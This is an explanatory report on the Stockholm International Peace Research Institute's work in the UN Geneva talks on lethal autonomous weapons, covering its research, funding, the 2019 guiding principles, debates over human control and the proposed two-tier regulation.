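# SIPRI and the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons

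## What SIPRI does in the Geneva talks

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has studied armed conflict, armaments and arms control since 1966. Since 2014 it has followed the United Nations talks among states in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without human intervention. SIPRI has no vote in the talks, but it publishes research for the delegates, presents it to them at side events, and briefs and trains officials.

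### The treaty, the weapons and the law

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 framework treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. The parties needed only two years to reach consensus on banning blinding lasers, as the SIPRI researcher Vincent Boulanin noted in *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW* (2016). The talks on autonomy have taken far longer, partly because autonomy is a function engineers can build into many kinds of weapon, so there is no single object to ban.

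An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Some existing weapons meet this definition. Boulanin cites the Phalanx, a close-in defensive gun, and the Brimstone, a fire-and-forget missile, and says they have raised little concern because armed forces mostly use them in predictable surroundings, for defence or against objects.

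The legal standard is international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. SIPRI's August 2025 report *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* summarizes what IHL requires of attackers. Under the rule of distinction, they may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that spare civilians, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Applying these rules takes judgement about a particular place at a particular moment, which is why a weapon that picks its own targets poses a legal problem.

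States put the subject on the CCW's agenda in 2013. Informal meetings of experts followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running summary of the process. The treaty's Fifth Review Conference then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017 and has worked under successive mandates since. Under the latest mandate, which covers 2024 to 2026, the group is to formulate elements of an instrument without prejudging whether it would be legally binding. The mandates cover "lethal" autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. In December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's evolving draft, still had only a provisional description of a LAWS, with a reminder that no part of the text has consensus until all of it does.

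That reminder reflects the consensus rule, under which any state party can block a decision by objecting. In 2021 the group could not even agree on how to reflect its deliberations in its conclusions. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the sessions, complains in its *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3* that the rule works as a veto for a small minority of heavily armed states. The rule matters for judging SIPRI because a research institute can persuade almost every delegation and still see no decision adopted.

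### A seat without a vote

All states parties belong to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), and civil society and academia may attend, according to *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) alongside UN bodies and the European Union. It lists Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots as non-governmental organizations, and SIPRI in a separate paragraph of "entities", with universities and the RAND Corporation.

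SIPRI's access to the talks as an observer is not secure. At the 2023 meeting that settled the GGE's new mandate, observers had to leave the room while states discussed it (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*). In 2024 Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only on the understanding that each non-governmental body would speak once, informally, after states had finished discussing the substance (quoted in Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*). The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, has been more welcoming. In January 2026 he took observers through changes to his draft in an online consultation (Reaching Critical Will, 2026).

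SIPRI says it wants to inform states and experts and to make the discussion more concrete and structured. It often tells states what to do, but its advice on weapon reviews, bias and procurement concerns how to carry out law and policy that states already accept, and a government can follow nearly all of it without taking a side on a treaty. State delegations, by contrast, defend national positions and can block decisions. The ICRC can't block decisions, but it has had its own legal position on AWS since May 2021, and its president joined the UN Secretary-General in calling for a binding instrument by the end of 2026, a call that delegates echoed in UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition, campaigns for a treaty.

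### Research for delegates, 2014–17

In the first years of the talks, basic knowledge was scarce. Boulanin's 2016 paper drew on official statements and interviews, including interviews with representatives of eleven states. None of these representatives seemed willing to go beyond what their country had already said in public. Several other governments declined to be interviewed because their positions were still at an early stage. Only 65 states had expressed any view since 2013.

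Boulanin sorted the more active states into four groups based on their statements. Nine, including Cuba, Pakistan and the Holy See, wanted a ban. Eighteen, including Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland, welcomed "meaningful human control", a phrase coined by the British NGO Article 36, as a framework for discussion. Six established Western military powers, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, did not want to rush. China, India and Russia also valued autonomy in weapons but feared an arms race that would widen the American lead. Boulanin recommended a GGE and warned that the major military powers would resist any mandate that could lead to a new protocol.

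Other papers dealt with the technology. Boulanin described a December 2016 working paper on what autonomy is and how it works as "an attempt to respond" to a demand from states parties. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a much larger survey, followed a year later. According to SIPRI's summary, a central finding was that the technology for acquiring targets autonomously dates from the 1970s, but its performance drops quickly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. This was useful to delegates who had been debating hypothetical machines, because it tied the argument to equipment that armed forces already owned. However, the finding concerns the technology of 2017 and is limited evidence of what a system built with current AI can perceive.

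### Side events: weapon reviews, bias, procurement

The role of outside experts changed when the talks moved from informal meetings to a GGE. Just Security, a law and policy site, observed at the time that the informal meetings had consisted mostly of expert presentations, whereas the GGE would centre on discussion among states. One of the remaining ways for experts to contribute was through side events, which are open meetings that a state or organisation holds outside the formal session. The GGE's 2018 report names these events as a channel for expertise.

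SIPRI's event of 10 April 2018 dealt with Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. (The NGO Article 36 is named after it.) The article obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. AWS make this review harder because reviewers have to judge whether a weapon that selects targets itself will follow the rules on targeting, which may take extensive and expensive testing.

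Boulanin moderated the discussion and, according to Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018), opened by saying that states must connect legal boundaries to technological limits as they develop new arms. Netta Goussac, then a legal adviser at the ICRC and later a SIPRI researcher, urged states to start reviews early in development and regretted that few had a national protocol for them. Richard Moyes of the NGO Article 36 wanted reviewers to look for several avenues of human control. Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency said that an autonomous system works only within its "design space", the conditions its engineers planned for, and soon becomes unpredictable outside it.

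SIPRI's own requests to states are easier to find in its publications. Boulanin argued in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (2015) that more interaction between states would help them identify best practices and cut the cost of testing. In December 2017, SIPRI published a compendium of how nine countries conduct their reviews, to encourage others to comply.

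Campaigners feared that discussing Article 36 reviews let military powers avoid the ethical question of whether a machine should decide to kill at all. China and India objected that the reviews are national procedures without international oversight, and that states might interpret the law inconsistently. Boulanin reported both objections in 2016 and still wrote that the value of reviews "cannot be stressed highly enough". SIPRI's proposal for shared standards and more transparency partly addresses China and India's objections, but not the campaigners' concern.

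The event of 5 March 2025 was about bias in autonomous weapon systems. Speakers came from SIPRI, the ICRC and the governments of Pakistan, Panama and the United Kingdom, and SIPRI (2025) counted over 70 attendees. The speakers argued that overlooking bias, for instance around gender, ability and culture, may lead these systems to misidentify targets and do disproportionate harm, and they identified steps states could take.

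Laura Bruun and Marta Bo then made the full argument in the August report. They define bias as an AI system's unintentional, systemic and unfair inclination towards or against certain people, and describe two ways it can cause harm. First, the system may mistake a protected person for a target. If its training data associate groups of young armed men with the enemy, for example, it may flag men who are hunting or celebrating with gunfire. Second, the system may fail to notice someone. If its training images included nobody in a wheelchair, it may not register a wheelchair user near the target, and the estimate of civilian harm will be too low. These errors bear on the principles of distinction and proportionality, respectively. Whether either amounts to a violation depends largely on whether someone could reasonably have foreseen the bias, and negligence may be enough to breach the duty to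 take precautions.

From this the report draws three requests to states:

- build national expertise on bias into the procurement of military AI;
- spell out what IHL requires in dealing with bias;
- use the risk of bias to help decide which limits AWS need.

The last report has the strongest implications for how these weapons could be used. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted thought that AI-enabled AWS should be kept out of populated areas, and that limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature would greatly reduce the harm. That limit would rule out attacks on people. The report also acknowledges that data that represent a local population well may require more surveillance of that population.

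Ray Acheson of Reaching Critical Will spoke when SIPRI took the report to New York that October. In *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, Acheson (2025) called the report helpful on what bias is and how it appears, then raised a case that SIPRI's definition leaves out, in which someone deliberately programs a weapon to attack people who bear certain markers. Acheson also asked why states should put AI into military systems at all, whereas SIPRI's report assumes that many will.

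SIPRI held an event on the procurement of military AI with Canada's Department of National Defence on 3 March 2026. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin 2026) starts from the pressure on armed forces to buy AI quickly. Officials make many of the decisions that determine how people can later use or supervise a weapon when they write the requirements and sign the contract. An army that has not asked for a means of oversight by then may find it difficult to add one. The event flyer, *Responsible procurement of military AI* (SIPRI 2026), links procurement to the GGE because it is the stage at which states specify human–machine interaction and conduct legal reviews.

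Goussac and Boulanin ask states to write their legal duties and AI principles into procurement procedures, and to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols. They also want procurement on the agenda of international discussions. They found it "difficult to establish" how far states already do any of this, even with evidence from interviews and a closed workshop.

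### Monitoring, training and New York

SIPRI does much of its work outside public speeches and panels. It reports that three of its researchers monitored the debate, presented findings and held bilateral talks with states at the GGE session of 1–5 September 2025. SIPRI also uses its monitoring in the SIPRI Yearbook's account of the talks. On 10 November 2025 it held a public webinar on possible next steps for multilateral policy on AWS. Its other listed activities include a two-day scenario exercise on limits for AWS and a short course on international law and military AI, held in The Hague with the Asser Institute. SIPRI's *Annual Review 2025* (2026) also mentions closed-door dialogues and training for government officials. Outsiders can't easily assess these, though a conversation with a delegate who is about to draft a statement may well have more influence than a panel.

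SIPRI also works at the UN General Assembly's First Committee in New York, which deals with disarmament and can adopt resolutions by majority vote. In October 2025 SIPRI held two side events there. According to its newsletter, Germany co-organised the one on bias, and the Netherlands and Switzerland joined SIPRI for the launch of a report on multilateral policy.

### Who pays

Those co-hosts also fund SIPRI's AWS work. Germany's foreign office paid for the bias project. Canada's defence department and the Dutch defence ministry supported the procurement report. For the report on multilateral policy, SIPRI (2025) thanks the foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland. SIPRI names these five countries as the funders of its AWS work overall, but the 2016 paper, which addressed its recommendations to the European Union, also received EU money.

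The five funders do not cover the full range of national positions that Boulanin mapped in 2016. Four belonged to the group that favoured meaningful human control, and the fifth, Canada, belonged to the cautious Western powers. No funder came from the states that then wanted a ban, or from China, India or Russia. The Netherlands, one of the funders, also supplies the GGE's chair.

Funding of this kind probably affects what SIPRI studies more than what it finds. In March 2024, for example, Germany was one of nine states that submitted a working paper on bias in AWS to the GGE, and SIPRI (2024) cites it in its first paper on the subject, published that December. Panama, another of the nine, spoke at the 2025 side event. The findings are somewhat uncomfortable for the funders. Limiting AWS targets to objects that are military by nature would bind German forces too, and Goussac and Boulanin warn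 that close work with suppliers may let industry shape military requirements.

SIPRI calls itself an independent institute, and its publications state that the governing board is not responsible for the views in them. But it depends on external projects for most of its income. In 2025 these projects brought in 78.9 million kronor, about 70 per cent of an operating income of 112.6 million, while a core grant from the Swedish parliament brought in 28.4 million. In a note beside the figures, SIPRI says that stable, long-term funding is "crucial" to maintaining its independent research.

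### Traces of influence

People outside SIPRI have used its work. Stop Killer Robots offers the 2017 survey to campaigners as a resource on its page *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapons Systems*. UNA-UK (2018), a British association that supports the UN, used the survey's count of 381 autonomous systems for defence purposes, 175 of them in weapon systems. Because both groups are campaigners and advocates, their use of the survey shows that it circulated but doesn't show that it influenced any government.

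Official records contain little evidence of SIPRI's influence. The GGE's 2018 report records SIPRI's attendance and thanks civil society in general terms, but none of the experts it names as presenting to the group that year came from SIPRI. The report also mentions proposals to share practice on Article 36 reviews, which SIPRI had been asking for, but Germany, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States had already called for such sharing in 2015. States also raised the issue of bias before SIPRI, which added the legal analysis. According to Digital Watch's summary, the GGE listed possible bias in data sets as a matter for further review in 2019, so SIPRI's 2025 report slightly overstates the case when it says that CCW outcome documents do not reflect the issue.

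Most of the remaining evidence of SIPRI's influence on the talks comes from SIPRI itself. It reports that its procurement research "was welcomed" at the March 2026 event, without saying by whom. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* (2026) confirms that the fifty-minute briefing was on the programme before the day's business. In its accounts of the 2025 and 2026 events, SIPRI names no working paper, national statement or chair's draft that took up one of its proposals. The annual review says that UN reporting cited SIPRI extensively in 2025, but the report it singles out is about military spending.

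## The 11 guiding principles and the question of human control

In 2019 the GGE agreed on 11 guiding principles for LAWS, and the states parties to the CCW adopted them that November. Under these principles, existing law applies to the weapons and people remain responsible for them. The principles leave open how much control people must keep over a weapon, and SIPRI's researchers have written several reports on that question.

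### The text

The principles carry the letters (a) to (k) and fall into four groups:

- Existing law applies. IHL covers LAWS as it covers every other weapon (a), and states should consider how the new technology might help them uphold the law (h).
- People keep the responsibility. Humans answer for decisions to use a weapon, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine (b). The interaction between people and machines should ensure that any use is lawful (c). States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using these weapons, including through a responsible chain of human command (d).
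- States review and safeguard their weapons. They must carry out Article 36 reviews of new weapons (e). They should consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorists acquire the weapon (f), and they should assess and reduce risks from design through to deployment (g).
- The talks have bounds. Policymakers should not treat machines as if they were people (i) or hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology (j), and the CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject (k).

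The list prohibits nothing new, and states affirmed it "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Parts of it add almost nothing. Under principle (a), IHL applies to these weapons, but Richard Moyes pointed out in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019) that no state in the talks had argued otherwise. He also objected that the principles never mention human rights law, which matters when someone uses such a weapon outside armed conflict.

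### How ten became eleven

Some of the principles go back to the GGE's first report. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*, the group had concluded by November 2017 that IHL applies fully to LAWS, that states remain responsible for deploying them, and that its own work should not hamper civilian research. It also wanted to look further at human–machine interaction, its term for the ways people direct, supervise or limit a weapon over its life cycle. But none of the ten "possible guiding principles" the group agreed on in 2018 dealt specifically with that interaction.

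The GGE closed the gap the following year under a new chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, when it recommended dropping the word "possible" and adding principle (c). Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin describe these changes in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, their section of the 2020 SIPRI Yearbook, and link the addition to states' growing attention to human control.

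Under principle (c), human–machine interaction should ensure that any use of a weapon complies with international law, IHL in particular. This interaction may take various forms and occur at various stages of the weapon's life cycle. Under the same principle, states should consider a range of factors when they determine its "quality and extent", including the operational context and what the whole system can do.

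Moyes thought this useful because it ties the human role to legality, but "only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". Even "operational context" is vague. Article 36 noted that it could mean the circumstances of one particular operation or something as broad as use at sea.

### What SIPRI counted as progress

Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin judged that the GGE had made significant progress on substance between 2017 and 2019, because a consensus had emerged that autonomy in weapon systems "cannot be unlimited". None of the principles contains those words, which they drew from the discussions as a whole. The agreement they describe is limited, because a government that expects machines to handle most targeting lawfully one day can accept principles (b) and (c), provided that some person or institution remains accountable.

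They also recorded that states could not agree on the type and degree of human control to require at each stage of a weapon's life. Austria, Brazil and Mexico wanted ethics to count alongside legal and military considerations, and argued that ethics requires direct human agency in decisions to use force. Many states wanted a new binding instrument, whereas Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States considered existing IHL sufficient.

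States also disagreed about vocabulary. Most used "human control", the most common term since the talks began. The United States preferred "human judgement", in line with a Pentagon directive that requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Australia spoke of a "system of control" that covers everything from design and training to use. Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom offered compromises such as "human supervision" and "human involvement".

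Earlier GGE reports had used "human control" as a standalone term. The 2019 report dropped this usage at the insistence of the US delegation, and Brazil and Costa Rica were among those that criticised the change. "Human–machine interaction" became the overarching term, with "elements of control and judgement" under it. The new term was easier to accept because it does not specify how much control the human has, so it covers both an operator who approves every shot and one who switches the weapon on and walks away.

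### The commentaries of 2020

The next chair, Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, asked states to explain in writing how they would put the principles into practice at home. This also kept the discussion going while the pandemic disrupted meetings. Twenty-six states parties, the Non-Aligned Movement and civil society organisations sent in 23 commentaries and working papers. Bruun, in the 2021 Yearbook's section, again titled *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, reports the six points of agreement that Kārkliņš found in them:

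- IHL applies to LAWS and regulates their use.
- The principles apply throughout a weapon's life cycle.
- States have more work to do on the type and extent of human involvement or control that compliance with the law requires.
- States need national measures to ensure lawful use.
- Legal reviews must pay particular attention to the unique characteristics of these technologies.
- The CCW remains the appropriate framework.

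Three of these points largely repeat principles (a), (e) and (k), and the one on human control is an agreement that the question is still open.

Bruun found somewhat more common ground by adding what delegates said at the September session. They agreed that human control is a means of complying with IHL, not an end in itself, that the control needed depends heavily on context, and that states can implement it through various national steps. They also saw control as a process that runs through the weapon's life, so a single act, such as pressing a button, would not be enough. However, Russia did not attend. The dispute over terms continued, with the United Kingdom and the United States now favouring "human–machine teaming". The Non-Aligned Movement thought the principles needed further work, while Finland and France considered them ready for national use.

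### Three kinds of control

SIPRI and the ICRC had meanwhile tried to describe human control in terms an armed force could apply. They held a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019 and published the results a year later. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that an AWS is triggered by its surroundings, so the person who activates it does not know exactly what it will hit, where or when.

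According to the authors, this makes IHL difficult to apply in three ways. An attacker has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and sensor readings cannot replace that judgment. The facts may change after the weapon is activated, for example when enemy soldiers leave a house and it stops being a lawful target. And attackers can limit a weapon's effects only if they can foresee them.

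The report proposes three kinds of control to reduce or compensate for this uncertainty:

- Controls on the weapon's parameters of use restrict its targets, its area and time of operation, and its effects. A force might let a system attack only incoming missiles, and have it deactivate itself if it malfunctions.
- Controls on the environment keep protected people and objects away. A navy might declare an exclusion zone and keep civilian ships out of it.
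- Controls through human–machine interaction let someone supervise and intervene. An operator might watch the system over a video link and veto an attack.

Together, these controls should ensure that users have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects where they use it, and that they exercise judgement and intent in each specific attack. This second condition requires effective influence over how the system functions.

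Principle (c) allows for human-machine interaction at various stages without ranking them. Boulanin and colleagues go well beyond this by putting the point of use first. They argue that good design and testing matter but cannot replace measures that let the user judge a particular attack in its context.

The authors do not regard supervision as a cure-all either. People who only monitor a machine lose concentration, and they may trust it too much. If a system picks the target and a person merely rubber-stamps the choice, the result may be an AWS "masquerading" as a remote-controlled weapon. They also cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run unmanned vehicles safely:

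Nh = Nv + Np + 1

Here Nh is the number of people, Nv the number of vehicles and Np the number of payloads they carry. The one additional person is a safety officer. Two drones with one payload each would need five people. A military that adopts autonomy to save on staff is unlikely to want to use that many people.

### What the law permits, prohibits and requires

The 2020 report left it to states to clarify how many of these controls IHL already requires. SIPRI took up the legal side in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021) and again in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2023), which the British government funded. For the 2023 report, Bruun, Bo and Goussac drew on states' submissions to the GGE and on a closed workshop with 27 legal experts. They mostly describe differing opinions and seldom choose between them.

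They found wide agreement that IHL permits people to use autonomous functions to inform, support and carry out targeting decisions, within limits. Participants gave four reasons for a limit. First, some rules, such as the duties of "those who plan or decide upon an attack", explicitly address people. Second, machines cannot be accountable. Third, some judgements depend on context in ways that technical indicators cannot capture. Fourth, the Martens Clause keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" where no treaty covers a case.

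IHL prohibits a weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. All the workshop participants seemed to accept that this rules out a "predictably unpredictable" system, such as one that attacks everything that moves. They disagreed about a system that keeps learning after deployment. Some considered it unlawful however it was used, while a few thought learning could make a properly tested weapon more reliable.

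IHL requires that users be able to reasonably foresee and limit the effects of an attack. They need to know what kinds of target the system may strike, what could set it off or confuse it, and how they can intervene. But IHL sets no numerical limit on failure rates or uncertainty.

Bruun and colleagues conclude that states should work through concrete scenarios, because many of the answers depend on context. Doing so can show governments exactly where their interpretations of the law differ, but it gives them no reason to compromise.

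### A test case

Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a valley for two hours and attack any enemy tank it finds. After ninety minutes it detects a tank that the commander knew nothing about, and fires.

Under guiding principles (b) and (d), the people in the chain of command and the state behind them answer for a strike by an autonomous drone, so they cannot excuse it by saying that the drone chose the target. Principle (c) adds that human-machine interaction should ensure that the strike is lawful, and should take account of where the drone is used and what it can do.

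The guiding principles do not settle whether a commander must know about a particular target, such as a tank, before a weapon attacks it. The United States has told the GGE that a commander may use an autonomous function to engage specific targets unknown at the time of activation. As Bruun and colleagues explain, the United States accepts some uncertainty about when and where the weapon will strike, as long as the weapon keeps to its programmed type of target and a set area. Lawyers have traditionally read "specific military objective" as one person or object that the attacker has identified. Some of the experts at SIPRI's workshop would extend this to a class of objects, such as tanks. Others warned that IHL forbids attackers to treat separate targets as one, which could make it unlawful to send a drone after several tanks on one mission.

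It is also unclear when the attack began. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins at activation, because from then on the drone directly endangers anything in its area that fits the target profile. On that view, the commander's initial judgement has to cover the full two hours. The United States considers that activating a weapon might not by itself be an attack, while some workshop participants held that every shot is an attack. The answer matters because each new attack requires a new legal assessment and new precautions. Goussac co-wrote both SIPRI reports, but the 2023 report sets out the competing views without repeating the 2020 report's position.

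Suppose that villagers have gathered around the tank by the time the drone finds it. The tank is still a military objective and still matches the profile, so restricting the drone to tanks does not protect the villagers. A shorter search would have left less time for the situation to change, and a cordon might have kept people away. An operator with a live picture and enough time could call off the strike. If the enemy jams the link, the operator cannot intervene, and the villagers' safety depends on the other controls and on a fail-safe that stops the drone. This is why the SIPRI–ICRC report recommends combining all three kinds of control in most circumstances.

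SIPRI's measures would therefore give the commander a much better checklist than principle (c) does, but no way to determine whether two hours is too long or the valley too wide. Boulanin and colleagues found that no single combination of measures is likely to suit every situation. This is sensible advice for a commander, but it leaves treaty drafters without a threshold, so two governments could adopt the whole list and still disagree about this drone.

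### A legal duty or useful guidance?

Such cases reflect a dispute over whether IHL itself requires human control. Those who think it does point to rules that require judgement on the spot. An attacker must recognise when a soldier is surrendering, presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful. They argue that a person must make these judgements reasonably close in time to the use of force for the judgements to remain valid.

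The United States and the United Kingdom replied that the rules allow heavy reliance on autonomous functions, as long as decisions reflect human agency and people stay accountable. In their view, a person can exercise judgement well in advance if the technology and the circumstances allow, and autonomy may improve compliance. Germany, usually closer to the supporters of human control, has argued that the duty to take precautions does not necessarily require human intervention, and that a system may lawfully deactivate itself.

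Bruun and colleagues raise the central question of whether the limits are technical or legal, and they urge states to specify which kind they mean. Better machines will gradually remove today's limits if those limits exist only because sensors and software make mistakes, but not if they come from the nature of legal judgement. The request to specify may be the most useful thing in the report, since two delegations can support the same restriction for years before discovering that one of them regards it as temporary.

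By 2025 the chair's rolling text contained a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgement". It restored "control", which the United States had resisted in 2019, alongside "judgement", which the United States preferred. The chair also submitted a background paper on the concept, which put "judgement" before "control", and eleven European states contributed one on the "human element", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

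*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the 2026 Yearbook (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), reports that most states endorsed the phrase and valued control and judgement as different functions. Most also agreed that the level of control needed depends on the context, which principle (c) had already implied six years earlier. India and Israel had reservations. One question was whether the phrase would require such control during design, deployment and use. Principle (c) had left this open by referring to "various stages".

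The legal disagreement continued after the wording changed. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC maintained that IHL implicitly requires human control and judgement. The United States maintained that they offer useful guidance on how to comply with IHL but are not existing legal requirements.

The difference has practical consequences because military use of AWS is changing. According to the ICRC (2026), armed forces already use AWS against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision, but they are tending to loosen the constraints on where and against what they use them. If Austria is right, a force that loosens these constraints too far breaks the law by giving up control. On the American view, it only departs from good practice, unless its use of the weapon violates another rule.

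## The two-tiered approach: what to prohibit and what to regulate

States disagreed about how much human control the law requires, but most came to support a two-tiered approach to new rules, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons (tier 1) and regulate all the others (tier 2). SIPRI's researchers have followed the idea since 2021, and in 2024 they published the results of an exercise in which experts applied it to two hypothetical weapons.

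### What the tiers contain

In the approach described in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024), tier 1 bans any kind of AWS, and any way of using one, that could never be lawful. Tier 2 sets limits and requirements for developing and using all other AWS. Limits restrict what people may do with a weapon, for instance by confining it to certain targets, while requirements oblige them to take steps such as training the operators.

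Some older treaties also mix prohibitions with restrictions. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons, for example, prohibits dropping them from the air on a military objective within a concentration of civilians but does not outlaw them altogether. States have also proposed other ways to divide the tiers for AWS, such as rules for development in tier 1 and rules for use in tier 2, so two delegations can both endorse "two tiers" but have different documents in mind.

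A total ban would leave nothing to regulate. A code of conduct, which the United States promoted in 2021, would not have to prohibit any weapon. Bruun writes in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a section of the 2022 Yearbook, that supporters of the code thought positive obligations and a clarification of existing law would be enough.

Also in 2021, France and Germany inspired a proposal to sort weapons by their degree of autonomy. States would prohibit fully autonomous systems and regulate partially autonomous ones. This is technically a two-tiered scheme too, but several delegations doubted that regulators could draw a line between full and partial autonomy. The proposal also wouldn't address most states' concern about where armed forces use a weapon and against what targets, as the muted reaction to the Phalanx gun suggests.

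The two-tiered approach leaves open whether the rules would be legally binding. States could write the two tiers into a new CCW protocol or a political declaration. In 2022 the head of the US delegation said repeatedly that "form should follow function", meaning that states should first agree on which limits they need.

### Ten proposals and two camps

In 2021 Bruun saw consensus emerging that states should regulate AWS based on how people use them rather than their level of autonomy, and that they should prohibit AWS that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. The GGE also considered banning "inherently unpredictable" systems and using "meaningful human control" as the test, but could not agree on the details.

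States submitted ten written proposals the following year. In the 2023 Yearbook's section of the same title, Boulanin divided them by whether they treated existing IHL as sufficient. Three proposals did so: one from the United Kingdom, one from Russia, and a joint proposal by the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. These three focused on voluntary measures to help states comply with IHL.

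The other seven assumed that AWS need new limits and requirements. Five called for a binding instrument: one from Chile and Mexico, one from the Non-Aligned Movement, and three from overlapping groups that included Argentina. China's paper and a joint paper by Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden supported two tiers without calling for binding rules. Membership in Boulanin's second camp therefore does not imply support for a treaty.

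The camps were also closer than the division suggests. All ten proposals used IHL as their baseline, and the United States acknowledged that its proposal and the two-tiered approach did not necessarily exclude each other. Little of this appeared in the GGE's report. Russia, Cuba and, to some extent, India criticised most of the chair's draft, and the group could agree only that consideration of the proposals should "intensify" in 2023.

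### The draft of 2023 and what states adopted

The chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, returned in May 2023 with a more ambitious draft. Boulanin, in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, quotes both the draft and the wording that states adopted.

| Clause | Chair's draft | Adopted conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | Weapons that, once activated, can identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further intervention | None |
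| Prohibition | No deployment or use if the effects in attacks "cannot be anticipated and controlled", as IHL requires | No use if the weapons are "incapable of being used in compliance with IHL" |
| Design | Systems sufficiently predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable | No equivalent among the conclusions Boulanin quotes |
| Human intervention | Those responsible must be able, "where feasible, to interrupt, disable or otherwise control the system" | Control "is needed to uphold compliance with international law" |
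| Accountability | A responsible chain of command, a design that allows investigators to attribute responsibility, training, and mechanisms for reporting and investigating incidents | Training only |
| Unintended engagements | Systems predictable and reliable enough for people to understand the expected consequences | None |

Boulanin called the agreed prohibition "rather tautological". Under the adopted sentence, a weapons reviewer must first establish that a weapon has no lawful use, and IHL already forbids any such weapon. This test is also very hard to meet, because a weapon with even one lawful use, such as against a warship on the open sea, is not "incapable" of complying. Under the draft, the reviewer could have asked whether anyone can anticipate and control what the weapon does in an attack, which testing can help answer.

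Ecuador, Austria and Cuba wanted to extend the draft's prohibition to weapons that are not predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable. The United States objected that these terms do not appear in IHL. Russia proposed deleting the whole sentence.

The United States and the United Kingdom also resisted such terms in the clause on design, although both had adopted similar principles for their own armed forces. They argued that the clause on interrupting an attack would set a higher standard than other weapons have to meet. States kept the reference to control only by removing the word "human" before it. China found the proposed characterisation unclear, and Russia said the group had not discussed it enough. On accountability, Russia considered the measures a matter for each state, and India opposed a mechanism to investigate incidents.

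The GGE retained some of tier 2 in its 2023 report. It accepted that compliance may require limits on an AWS's targets and on the duration and area of its attacks, much like the controls on parameters of use that SIPRI and the ICRC proposed in 2020.

### Beta-100

SIPRI followed its own advice to work through concrete scenarios by asking a group of experts to assess two hypothetical weapons. The experts met in Stockholm on 22–23 January 2024, and Bruun thanks 22 of them by name. They included military lawyers and policy advisers from governments on six continents, and people from civil society, academia and the ICRC. The discussion was confidential, so the report does not attribute views to anyone.

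Most participants were IHL lawyers, and Bruun acknowledges that ethical and human rights arguments received less attention as a result. "About half" of the participants, whom SIPRI had selected for their range of views, is only about eleven people. The foreign ministries of Sweden, the Netherlands and Switzerland paid for the project. Sweden and the Netherlands had co-sponsored the European two-tier proposal in 2022.

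The participants judged two weapons: Alpha-100, which targeted tanks, and Beta-100, which targeted people. For each weapon, they first considered whether its design or intended use was unacceptable in itself. SIPRI then gave them a mission and asked which controls they would require.

Beta-100 is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. It can search up to 15 square kilometres (20 in one of the report's diagrams) for 20 minutes and carries a payload of 1.5 kilograms. Its main use is in places where communications fail and nobody can call it back. SIPRI described three versions:

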